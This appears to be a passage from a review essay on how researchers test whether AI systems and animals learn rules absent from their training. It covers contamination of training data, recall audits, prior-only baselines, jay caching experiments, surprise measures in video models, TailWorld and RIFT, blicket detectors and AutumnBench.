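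They also tested eight versions of vintage models on 1,744 historical events. For events after the cutoff, no version got both the year and the details right more than 0.1% of the time, or the details alone more than 0.9% of the time. These low rates are less reassuring for models that also recall little from before their cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leakage, but it also gave no fully correct answer about events before its cutoff. The version of TypewriterLM with the 0.1% rate got 6.2% of earlier events fully right. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text contains about 16 of them for each one it gets right.

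*Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, notes that a cleaned corpus is evidence only about the data, so it also measures the probability the model assigns to later-written chronicles, year by year. This probability falls gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the last part of the corpus stop at 1820. It also falls for a model whose training data included one of the test chronicles, so the fall does not prove that later text was absent from training.

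With modern text, testers usually search the training data for copies of the test and remove them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, looked for matching runs of eight words or word pieces. It acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated test items.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters miss. They searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that teach the solution to a test item in different words. The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the earlier training text. Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the contest problems in the CodeForces test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

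The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Researchers could not have found these problems if the training data had been secret.

### Generated environments and private test sets

Testers can use a program to generate more environments than any system could have stored. If each of ten switches can operate any one of ten devices, there are ten billion possible wirings, so a random one is almost certainly new. But only the wiring is new. Every wiring follows the rule that each switch operates one device, and a system can learn that rule from other wirings.

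Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or new versions of 125 problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on those problems and on 125 others left out of the fine-tuning. Training on the most similar non-duplicates in the corpus barely raised accuracy.

Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, which weakly suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR. The evidence is weak because the model scored close to chance on those puzzles throughout. The training examples also included worked solutions from a stronger model, and using solutions from a better model raised the scores further, so some of the gain may come from imitating good reasoning.

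In a more realistic mixture, duplicates of each problem made up four in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data. Scores on the unpractised problems still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. However, the duplicates of all 125 problems together made up 5% of the mixture.

Anyone who can run the program that generates a test's environments can train a model on its output, and that model may do better on every future environment the program produces. The tester can keep the program secret or hold back a whole family of rules, such as those in which one device switches another off.

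Testers also use private test sets to keep tasks secret. In ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the benchmark's 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One evaluation set is public, a semi-private one is used for the live leaderboard, and a private one determines the final contest ranking. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, similarly keeps games private.

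Private test sets become less reliable with use, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the tasks there, and because entrants can adjust their systems to leaderboard scores. Public tasks become unreliable faster. *PotARCin* (2026) cites reports that models including o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It introduces and publishes 50 new handmade tasks, along with programs that generate more, so later models may have trained on these too.

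A secret task may still follow a rule that appeared in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, whose makers relied heavily on artificially generated training data, scored 24% on the private tasks. That data presumably did not include the private grids, but it may have included some of the transformation rules behind them.

### Altered laws and new publications

A tester who alters a published law does not have to keep the original out of training. It is better if the system knows the original, because an answer based on it will be recognisably wrong. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gravity that weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then leaves about 35% of the force, compared with 25% under Newton's law.

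The altered law has to differ from the original by enough for the test to detect. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) checks this by scoring each original law on data from its altered version and each altered law on data from the original. Every law fails on the other's data.

The altered law may already be in the literature. One example from Huang and colleagues adds a term to a published formula for earthquake shaking, to account for the energy that waves lose as they travel through rock. Seismologists use such terms in other shaking formulas, so at most the combination is new, and a model's training data may include a very similar law.

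Testers can also use results published after the model's training ended. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, did this with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. They gave a language model a graph's name and its list of variables and asked for the links. The model answered perfectly for three small, widely used graphs but found no correct links for four graphs from recent papers.

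They caution that this does not conclusively rule out memorisation, and that new graphs mix established relationships with new ones. Another result in the paper makes the zeros harder to interpret. On one of the four graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, a method that builds the graph by querying a language model scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means every link is right and none is invented. A model can evidently contain useful information about links it fails to list when asked for them all at once.

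Dates are also less reliable than they seem. Zhao and colleagues use a paper only if both its journal version and its first preprint came out after the model's cutoff, but they have to rely on the cutoff the developer reports, which Luo and colleagues note can differ from the effective one. Newer models also have later cutoffs, so material that was new to earlier models may not be new to them. Two of the four "new" causal graphs, for example, come from a February 2022 preprint that may well be in current models' training data.

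### The SciLaws-Bench recall audit

Testers can also ask a model for the rule before showing it any evidence. Huang and colleagues did this with 14 models to see how often they could write the best published formula without seeing the data. The problems came from SciLaws-Bench, a collection of 118 problems from current research, each with data and published formulas.

The prompt described the quantity to predict and each input, with names, symbols, units and typical ranges. It contained no measurements, citations or text from the papers. The model made five attempts to write the standard formula as a short Python function. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each attempt had the same structure as the published formula. The variables, exponents, number of terms and type of function had to match, but the values of fitted constants did not. A formula counted as recalled if at least three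 of the five attempts matched.

Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all 14 models, including the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption and the Gutenberg–Richter law of earthquake frequency. Of the rest, 61 were recalled by some models and 46 by none. Recall ranged from 15.3% of the formulas for GPT-4o-mini to 44.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Two checks suggest that the audit measures what it should. The judge agreed with the majority of five human experts on 89% of 135 sampled attempts. In the same audit, ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 58.8% of the textbook physics formulas in AI Feynman, compared with 28.3% in SciLaws-Bench.

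The three-out-of-five threshold is a strict standard for recall, though, if the aim is to show absence. A model that writes the right formula in one attempt out of five on average has only about a 6% chance of getting three or more matches. If all 14 models were like that, and their results were independent, the formula would still land in the "recalled by none" group about 43% of the time. Yet such a model could propose several formulas during the real test, try each against the data, and keep the one that fits. "Recalled by none" therefore means that none of the models readily produces the formula, which is a weaker claim than absence from training.

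A match doesn't prove that the model memorized the rule either, because a model can sometimes work out a simple formula from the units. This makes little difference to the tester, since either way the model has the answer before it has any evidence.

The audit also covers only the published formulas. In the other half of SciLaws-Bench, models have to discover altered versions of these formulas, and a model that fails to recall the original might still be able to guess the alteration.

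### The prior-only baseline

A tester can measure such guessing by running the same test without any evidence about the rule in force. The resulting score is the *prior-only baseline*. Zhao and colleagues include it for every task in SciGame, where the system predicts measurements governed by an original or altered law. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and falls towards 0 as the errors grow.

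Without any observations or candidate formulas, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on classic laws, 0.30 on laws from papers published after its reported cutoff, and 0.09 on altered versions of those recent laws. It could therefore guess the recent laws to some extent. A system that scored 0.35 on them after seeing data would have learned very little from the data, but the same score on the altered versions would be a large improvement over guessing.

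Testers need separate baselines for original and altered laws. In some SciGame tasks, the system receives both formulas and has to find out which one applies. A system that always picks the original formula would score 100% on the original laws and 0% on the altered ones. With equal numbers of each, its combined score would be 50%, the same as random guessing would be expected to produce, which would hide its strong preference for the original formula.

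A low baseline shows that the system did not apply the rule by default, but the rule could still have been in its training data. A few measurements might be enough for a model to start applying a law it learned in training. The baseline is most convincing when testers also have reason to think the rule is absent from the literature.

### A matched control without a rule

When a tester teaches a rule by fine-tuning, the model may learn only the general range of the answers and sometimes give the right one by luck. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* by training a second copy of the model on answers that follow no rule.

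Testers use the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Under the rule "sum plus 18", the answer to 5 + 3 is 26. One copy of the model trains on 57 additions that follow the rule and is tested on the other 24. A control copy trains on the same 57 additions, but testers draw a separate random number from 1 to 18 for each addition and add that to the sum instead. Nobody can infer the control's answers to the 24 held-out additions from the 57 it saw, so it can only get them right by chance. If the rule-trained copy got 18 right and the control got 2, the tester would attribute about 16 of the 18 correct answers to the rule.

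The control does not quite match the rule, because the rule's answers run from 20 to 36 and the control's can be anything from 3 to 36. The rule's answers also cluster. Nine of the 81 additions have the answer 28, so a model that always answered 28 would be right 11% of the time. In the control, no fixed answer would be right more than about 6% of the time on average. The control therefore slightly understates how often a model could be right by luck under the rule.

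The toolkit has a better-matched control for its harder rule, which adds 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 otherwise. This control uses the rule's answers, shuffled among the additions, so each answer appears equally often under the rule and in the control.

Two other precautions matter with so few test items. Some runs start from a model that has already learned made-up answers, so Marques and colleagues leave out any addition whose made-up answer happens to equal the one the new rule requires. They also report exact confidence intervals, which are wide, so 12 hits out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 71%.

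Beating the control shows that the model extended the rule to new additions, but not that it learned anything deep about rules, because according to the manual, a model that can already add only has to attach a constant.

### Whether anything is new to a model trained on most public text

A sceptic can object that none of this shows that a rule is new to a model trained on most of what people have put online, since that text includes discussions of base 9, gravity with a different exponent and oddly wired boxes. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of a test from the training data is not enough, because the data may still contain related material that points to the answer.

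A test can use familiar ingredients as long as the system can't get the answer from stored pairings of problems and answers. In the earlier base-9 example, the language model's training covered digits, addition and base 9, but the model still has to work out the answer unless it has stored that exact sum. Familiar ingredients also help the tester, because they rule out unfamiliarity with base 9 as the reason for a wrong answer.

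This seems right, but it depends on what a cue-follower is allowed to do with its pairings. If it can combine two of them, it can handle the rewired switch. So a tester who claims that a rule was absent from training should say which rival explanation this rules out, and ideally write a program that works the way that explanation describes and confirm that it fails the test.

A harder case is a model that was trained on thousands of altered rules and learned a general routine for finding what changed, replacing it, and working out the answer again. Its success depends on that training, but if the routine also works for rules absent from training, it does much of what a world model is supposed to do. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related objection, that developers may simply add all common tasks to the training data, and that models could be useful even if they generalised only to similar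 problems. They accept this as a possible aim, but reply that developers should then say so, and that even perfect interpolation between training examples may not be equivalent to handling cases outside them.

To find out how far such a routine extends, they recommend a second benchmark from the same domain, on which the model already scores well above chance. If practice raises the score on the first benchmark but doesn't change the score on the second, the model has probably learned only how to do the first test.

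## How an expectation is read from behaviour

Once testers know that a rule is new to a system, they still have to find out what the system expects to happen. They can usually ask a language model for its prediction, but a pigeon or a video generator can't answer, and a robot may act without making any prediction it could state. In those cases testers need a *readout*, a measurement that should differ depending on what the system expects.

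Some methods infer an expectation from what the system does before the outcome arrives, or from how it responds the first time it meets a changed situation. If the system produces numbers or video, the tester can also measure how far an event departs from the system's prediction, or check which of two possible futures the prediction more closely resembles.

### Action before the outcome

If a pigeon repeatedly sees a light for a few seconds and then gets food whatever it does, it will often start to peck at the light. It typically doesn't peck at a light that isn't followed by food. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, proposes that a pigeon that pecks in this way has come to expect food after the light. The peck comes before the food, so it can't be a reaction to the food on that trial.

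This inference assumes that only the expectation would produce the action, which is often false. Susan Milius, in *Science News*, gives the example of geese, which fly south before winter but don't necessarily plan to. She also mentions a cat that has learned to associate the sound of a car in the driveway with food. The cat probably expects to eat, but that association is enough to produce the expectation, so its behaviour isn't evidence of a world model.

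The opposite error is to conclude that a system expects nothing because it does nothing. Blodgett's rats knew more about their maze than they showed while the goal box was empty. The tester therefore has to give the system a reason to prepare. Suppose the system can put a weight on loose papers lying in front of the fan on the switch box. The tester tells it that switch B now lights the lamp, then presses B. If the system reaches for the weight before the fan moves, it seems to expect the fan to start. The tester should also press a switch that does nothing, in case the system weighs down the papers whenever somebody touches the box.

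This works only for the first press of B, before a cue-follower can store the new pairing.

### An unexpected chance to store food

In 2007, Raby and colleagues published a well-known test of first responses in western scrub-jays, which cache spare food, meaning they hide it and return for it later. Each jay's cage had a room at either side. On six consecutive days, the experimenters shut the bird in one of these rooms for the first two hours of the morning. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. The bird could eat freely for the rest of the day.

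According to Milius, the experimenters ground up the food during this phase so that the jays couldn't store it. Then, on a single evening, the experimenters served whole pine nuts and opened both rooms. The eight jays stored nuts mostly in the room without breakfast.

The jays might simply have associated that room with hunger. In a second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other kibble. When the birds unexpectedly got the chance to store both foods, they put more of the peanuts in the kibble room and more of the kibble in the peanut room.

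#### Why later trials count for less

Raby's jays had only one chance to store food, which rules out the mnemonic association hypothesis, an explanation that applies to many similar experiments. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes how a jay that finds its own nuts when it is hungry may remember hiding them there, and the reward makes it more likely to use the same place again. In studies with several rounds of storing and recovery, birds may have learned this way in the first round and repeated what had worked in the second and third. Raby's jays had never recovered anything from the rooms, so they could not have learned where to store food in this way.

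A test the subject has learned to expect has a similar weakness. Zentall points out that an animal trained on a question can prepare the answer as events happen, without having to recall them later. He therefore puts more weight on unexpected questions, such as a single probe trial inserted into a different task.

However, each animal provides very little data. A jay choosing at random between two rooms would favour the correct one about half the time, so a tester needs many jays. This is easier with AI systems, because the tester can return the system and its memory to their original state after every trial and collect a thousand first responses. Even then, an agent's first action may be an experiment. If the agent presses a switch to find out what it does, the tester learns nothing from the press about what outcome the agent expects.

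#### Explanations without planning

Milius quotes the psychologist Sara Shettleworth as saying that the jay results were the first to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously". Shettleworth also suggested one of the main alternative explanations, the compensatory caching hypothesis. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have not previously found it, which would spread their supplies and protect them from thieves. A jay with this tendency would pass both of Raby's experiments without anticipating what it will need the next day.

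Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built a simulated bird that can pass the test without planning ahead. For each food and storage site, the bird has a weight that affects how likely it is to store that food there. The weight slowly rises while the site is available and the bird is hungry for that food. In the room without breakfast, the bird stays hungry, so the weights for that room rise. In a room with only peanuts, it soon has enough peanuts but would still eat kibble, so the weight for storing kibble there rises. By evening, the weights favour the same choices as a plan for tomorrow's breakfast would, although the model has no representation of tomorrow.

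The simulated birds reproduced the main findings of 28 caching experiments at least as well as a rival model that plans by replaying remembered events. But Brea and colleagues fitted the settings separately to each experiment, because no single set captured the large differences between them. The result shows that a bird without foresight could behave like Raby's jays, but it is much weaker evidence that real jays work this way.

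Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensation predict opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in a repeating order, one a day for nine days, while food was present on alternate days. For birds that started with food, the schedule was:

| Room | First three visits | Next visit | Compensation predicts | Planning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | food, none, food | none | store less | store more |
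| 2 | none, food, none | food | store more | store less |
| 3 | food, none, food | none | store less | store more |

A planner might also store food only for the next day, and so put most of it in room 1. After the ninth visit, six jays got one chance to store food. A model in which the room made no difference fitted their choices best. An earlier version of the experiment, which used two kinds of food, gave the same result.

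This does not refute Raby's finding. The birds were a different species, spent 15 minutes in a room instead of two hours, and had to track two cycles at once. Amodio and colleagues also acknowledge that one trial from each of six birds could miss all but a very large effect. In *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) used the procedure that had worked with scrub-jays and did not find planning. Brea and colleagues think this study, also with six birds, may have been too small.

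An animal's first response is hard for a tester to interpret. The animal can't yet have learned from the consequences of that response, but it may be acting on a tendency it already had or on something else it learned beforehand.

### Surprise at impossible events

Because babies can't say what they expect, developmental psychologists use *violation-of-expectation* experiments. They show a baby two similar scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, and compare how long the baby looks at each. If the baby looks longer at the impossible scene, they take that as a sign that the baby expected something else.

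Researchers have adapted this method for models that predict video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a Meta model that predicts lists of numbers summarising the content of video frames, rather than pixels. Its encoder computes these numbers from the frames, and its predictor forecasts the numbers for the frames to come. When those frames arrive, the encoder processes them too, and the distance between the forecast and actual numbers is the model's surprise.

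The videos come in pairs that differ in one event. In both, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen, but in only one does it come out on the other side. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average prediction error. A positive score counts as correct, and guessing would give 50%. For a model that assigns probabilities to outcomes, the usual equivalent of E is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that it gave to what happened. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 then has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. A tester can also have the system itself report when an environment stops behaving as before, as in the change-detection tasks of Warrier and colleagues' AutumnBench.

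V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys collection of test videos, but in only 66% of pairs from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel, two other collections. Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, because superficial differences between the videos in a pair can happen to favour the right answer. These networks scored as high as 58% on one kind of violation, which makes 62% less impressive. The researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each model and kind of violation, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

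#### What else can raise the error

Averaging over a whole video can hide where the error comes from. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation becomes visible and calculated a second score from those regions alone. They applied both scores to 150 pairs, using a smaller V-JEPA model they had trained on video from head cameras worn by young children. At an early stage of training, the scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the whole-video score got right, the second score had the wrong sign on 19.

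The model did no better than guessing on either score at that stage, so noise may account for much of the disagreement. Agreement is not a sign of understanding either, since it was about 89% both before and after training.

A model's error can rise because a scene is hard to predict, so a higher error doesn't always mean that something broke the model's expectations. In one of Xu and Cai's examples, three models had larger errors on the possible video than on the impossible one around the time of the violation. Xu and Cai suggest, but did not test, that the cause was an object that moved only in the possible video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that surprise rose and fell in almost the same way in the possible and impossible versions of its examples, so a little noise could change which version had the higher average.

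An abrupt change can be unexpected without violating physics, so *LeWorldModel* (2026) tests its model on objects that suddenly change colour as well as on objects that jump to another place. The size of the surprise is also hard to compare between models. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) divides a model's error on a corrupted clip by its error on the normal one, but warns that a model with almost no error on the normal clip can get a very large ratio without having learned the dynamics any better.

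Even a perfect score on such pairs could come from either a world model or stored pairings. The impossible events break regularities that held throughout training, so a system that has only stored those regularities will also make a large error on them. On the original switch box, for example, a lit lamp with a still fan contradicts both the lookup table and the rule chain.

Surprise becomes more informative after a rule has changed. Suppose the tester has demonstrated the reversed lamp-fan rule without pressing B, and somebody then presses B. The fan should turn under the new rule but stay still under the old table. If the system's surprise is lower for a turning fan than for a still one, it has probably used the new rule, while the reverse result means it is following its old experience.

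### Comparing a prediction with two futures

Surprise measures how far a prediction is from what happened, so it doesn't show what the system expected instead. Comparing a generated video with a single real outcome has the same limitation. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison, with each scene filmed twice to measure how much real outcomes vary. To recognise a particular wrong expectation, the tester needs a second reference that shows what would have happened under the default rule.

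A disc slides without friction at 1 metre per second and hits an equally heavy pillar head-on. In a perfectly bouncy collision, the disc stops and the pillar moves off at 1 metre per second. *Restitution*, the speed at which the two separate divided by the speed at which they met, is then 1. If restitution is 0.2, the disc continues at 0.4 metres per second and the pillar moves at 0.6. If the bouncy collision is the default and the tester has demonstrated a restitution of 0.2, the disc should be 0.4 metres past the point of collision one second after impact. Under the default rule, it would still be at that point.

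In an invented example, a system that puts the disc at 0.35 metres is 0.05 metres from the demonstrated future and 0.35 metres from the default one, so it is following the demonstration. If it puts the disc at 0.05 metres, the two distances swap, and it is following the default. If it puts the disc at 0.75 metres, it misses the demonstrated future by 0.35 metres, just as the default-following prediction does, but it is 0.75 metres from the default future, and the two errors can be distinguished only by their distance from the default future.

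#### TailWorld

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison in a benchmark called TailWorld. Its two-dimensional scenes contain a disc and a movable round pillar, and its three-dimensional scenes contain a sphere and a movable cylinder. The rules differ in restitution, the ratio of the two masses, or both, while the objects' appearance stays the same.

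The system first sees a *calibration video* of up to six seconds, in which objects collide under a rule that was rare in training. It then sees the first half-second of another scene under the same rule, with different starting positions and speeds, and must predict the next five seconds. Nothing collides in that half-second, so it looks the same under the rare rule and the common one. The system can therefore learn which rule applies only from the calibration video. Copying the path from that video would give the wrong answer because the objects start elsewhere.

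The tester computes both futures from the same opening and withholds them from the system. Xiao and colleagues measure bias towards the default rule using cases in which the futures clearly diverge after a collision. They also keep cases in which the futures are almost the same. A large change in the prediction in these cases would mean the system was reacting to something in the video other than the rule.

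They then vary how strongly training favours the default. Common cases appear 1, 4 or 16 times as often as rare ones, while the rare ones always make up 5% of the training samples. That gives these shares:

| Common to rare | Rare cases | Common cases | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 to 1 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 16 to 1 | 5% | 80% | 15% |

The expected number of rare examples stays the same, so less practice with the rare rule doesn't explain why a system does worse at 16 to 1. But its training is also less varied, because the other cases shrink from 90% to 15%, and that could make it worse at working out rules. The distance to the default future helps to distinguish this effect from an expectation that the default rule will hold.

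#### How three systems did

Xiao and colleagues compared their system, RIFT (Rule Inference for Transfer), with several others. One was MaNGO, a learned physics simulator that adapts to a new environment from examples. Another was Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B, Nvidia's general video model, which they used without training it on these scenes. The table gives the distance in metres between predicted and true positions, averaged over both objects.

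| Scenes and measure | RIFT | MaNGO | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, average over five seconds | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 2D, final position | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 3D, average over five seconds | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 3D, final position | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

RIFT's errors were about half of MaNGO's or less. Cosmos did far worse, but its result is weak evidence about whether it can use a demonstrated rule, because it had no practice on the task and the testers had to recover the positions from its generated video. A video model may also fail to draw an outcome that it has been given. In *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the best video model still failed on over a quarter of paired scenes when the prompt contained the answer.

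These errors measure distance from the true future, so they do not show that MaNGO was following the default. The evidence for that comes from plotted examples, where MaNGO's paths after the collision stay closer to the future under the common rule than to the one under the demonstrated rule, while RIFT's paths stay close to the demonstrated future throughout.

A *rule-switching check* tests more directly whether the calibration video affects the prediction. Xiao and colleagues keep the opening fixed, change only the rule in the video, and see whether the prediction moves towards the future that the new rule would produce. They also measure how much lower the error is with the correct video than with an incorrect one. If a system does not use the video, its prediction does not move and the two errors are equal. RIFT's predictions moved in the right direction in every valid two-dimensional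 case, and it gained more from the correct video than the other systems did.

Xiao and colleagues also ran RIFT without a video, which gives a prior-only baseline. Errors were higher without the video, and a short video ending 0.6 seconds after the first collision reduced them substantially at all three training ratios.

#### What RIFT takes from training

RIFT predicts the next position p from the last two positions, plus a correction:

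next p = 2 × (current p) − (previous p) + b + Az

The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity. If an object has moved from 1.0 to 1.1 metres, they give 1.2 as its next position. The correction b depends on the current state but not on the rule. The list of numbers z represents the rule, and the matrix A converts it into an effect on motion in the current state. During the calibration video, RIFT has the positions and can solve for the z that best fits them. It then keeps z fixed and applies it to the new scene, recalculating b and A at every step.

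A short video may not determine z completely, so RIFT starts from a stored collection of rules that it estimated from its training environments. It adjusts each one to fit the video and gives it a cost E, which grows with the remaining error and with the size of the adjustment. It then chooses the rule with the lowest value of

E − τ log n

where n is how often that environment appeared in training and τ sets how much frequency counts. If τ is 1 and one environment was 16 times as frequent as another, the rare rule wins only if its cost is lower by more than log 16, or about 2.8. If τ is 0, frequency makes no difference.

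RIFT therefore derives its predictions from a separate representation of the rule, because its designers built it to do so. The results don't show that a general video model would learn to do the same, or that RIFT can learn a completely new kind of rule. TailWorld's rare rules and the starting states in its tests all occur in training, but Xiao and colleagues withhold particular pairings of the two, so TailWorld tests recombination. A system can pass by recognising a rare rule from training and applying it to a starting state it has never seen paired with that rule.

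## New rules in invented environments

New-rule tests, unlike TailWorld, are meant to use only rules that the system could not recognise from training. The system explores an invented environment and infers its rules. It is then asked a question that its exploration did not answer directly, so that it cannot pass by repeating what it has just seen.

### The blicket detector

The blicket detector, from developmental psychology, is one of the simplest environments of this kind. It is a box that lights up and plays music when somebody puts the right object on it. Experimenters tell children that the objects that start the machine are called "blickets", a made-up word. Blickets look like any other objects, so a child can identify them only from what the machine does.

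In 2001 Alison Gopnik and colleagues used the detector to test whether three- and four-year-olds only count how often an object and the music occur together. In one condition, block A set off the detector by itself, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. In another, the children saw each block alone three times, and A set off the detector every time while B did so twice. The detector went off in two of B's three appearances in both conditions, so a child who was only counting would judge B the same way in each. The children usually called B a blicket in the second condition but not in the first.

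The experimenters also put both blocks on the running machine and asked children to make it stop. The children mostly removed A. Theories of association in which cues compete for credit can still explain much of this, because A gets most of the credit for the music, leaving little for B.

In 2014 Christopher Lucas and colleagues varied the rule itself. They first showed young children and adults a machine that either responded to any single blicket or needed two at once. Then they brought out three new objects. D failed alone three times, E failed alone once, and D and F together started the machine twice. Which of them are blickets depends on the rule:

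| Object | If one blicket is enough | If it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| D | not a blicket | blicket |
| E | not a blicket | impossible to tell |
| F | blicket | blicket |

The machine ran in only two of the five trials with D, so counting how often it ran would rate D poorly after either kind of training. Children who had seen a machine that needed two blickets tended to accept D as a blicket. They had apparently applied that rule to objects for which they had no stored pairings. Adults were less willing to accept D and tended to assume by default that one blicket was enough.

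In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues tested language models on the detector and found the same preference. The models reliably worked out the rule when one blicket was enough, but did much worse when the machine needed a combination, even when the evidence for it was equally strong. The bias appeared across model families and sizes, and the models' answers resembled those of adults more than those of children.

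The researchers then had the models propose many candidate rules and eliminated the ones that the observations contradicted. This reduced the bias considerably, so the bias seems to have come partly from the models settling on a familiar rule too early. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

The combination rule also requires better experiments. Suppose a machine runs only when two particular objects out of eight, the blickets, are both on it. Testing the objects one at a time produces eight failures and leaves 28 pairs to try. A much faster method is to put all eight on the machine, then remove and replace each one in turn. The machine stops only when a blicket is missing, so nine tests are enough. A system that doesn't use this method may fail for lack of evidence, even if it could have drawn the right conclusion from the results.

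### AutumnBench

Larger environments allow more kinds of question. Warrier and colleagues set out a general procedure for asking them, called WorldTest, and used it to build AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in all. As described earlier, the system explores without a reward and can reset the world whenever it likes. It decides for itself when to stop. The tester then turns the world into a test:

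τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M is the original world and ξ contains the details of one question, such as which arrangement of coloured squares to produce. The procedure τ uses them to generate a modified world M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The system is told the type of task before it explores, but not the details in ξ. Because it can't rehearse the answer, it benefits from learning how the world works in general.

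Most of the worlds are 16 squares wide and high. The system can press an arrow key, click on a square, or do nothing and let time pass. In one world it moves a grey probe to search for hidden treasure, and a blue bar gives a noisy estimate of the distance to the nearest treasure. Other worlds imitate plant growth or sandcastle building. In 17 of the 43 worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results.

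Some of the rules are newer than others. Warrier and colleagues class 14 of the worlds as versions of known board, puzzle or turn-based games, including Nim, which certainly appears in language models' training data. A model that recognises Nim can recall its rules instead of inferring them.

#### Three ways to ask about a world

In *masked-frame prediction*, the system watches a sequence with some squares covered and chooses which of six options is under the cover in the last frame. Random guessing succeeds about 17% of the time.

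*Change detection* uses surprise to test what a system has learned about the rules. One rule changes partway through the test, and the system has to report the earliest step that reveals the change, which Warrier and colleagues define as the first step at which the observations become impossible under the old rules. In a world with random events, the system must therefore know which outcomes are impossible as well as which are likely.

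The scoring of change detection is generous to late answers. A report at the right step or one step before it scores 1, and anything earlier scores 0. A late report scores

1.377 / (1 − x e⁻ˣ) − 1.178

where x is the reported step divided by the true one. An answer at twice the true step still scores about 0.71, and the score never falls below about 0.2 however late the answer comes. A system that always names a late step would collect partial credit without detecting anything.

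In *planning*, the system has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and it can no longer reset the world. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. This task tests expectations the least directly of the three, but a random sequence of actions will rarely produce a complicated arrangement.

#### What "human" means in the results

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and compared the results with those of five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People scored close to perfect, and higher than every model on all three types of task and in every environment.

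However, "human" here means the 80th-percentile score on each problem. When answers can only be right or wrong, five successes in 20 attempts are enough for a full human score. In masked-frame prediction, which has six options, 20 people guessing at random would get at least five right on about 23% of problems. Each model had only one attempt at each problem. If a model and a crowd of people both succeeded on exactly a quarter of their attempts at every problem, the model would score 25% and "human" would score 100%.

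Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile to represent an engaged person, because online participants vary a lot in effort. That aim is reasonable, but the result combines good attempts by different people. It shows that people can solve these problems, and it exaggerates how far ahead of the models an ordinary person was.

#### Resets and stubborn rules

After a reset, people also tended to repeat more of their earlier actions than the models did. Repeating a sequence with one change shows what difference that change makes, as in a controlled experiment. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between actions before and after a reset, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments, whereas o3 reset at least once in all but three.

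The paper's statistic on resets and doing nothing is weaker evidence. Each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while the two together made up under 7% of every model's. But these figures count each distinct action once, so a system that clicks on many different squares gets a low percentage however often it resets. The people's version of the test also advanced by itself several frames a second and recorded a "do nothing" whenever they paused, while the models had no time limit on each step.

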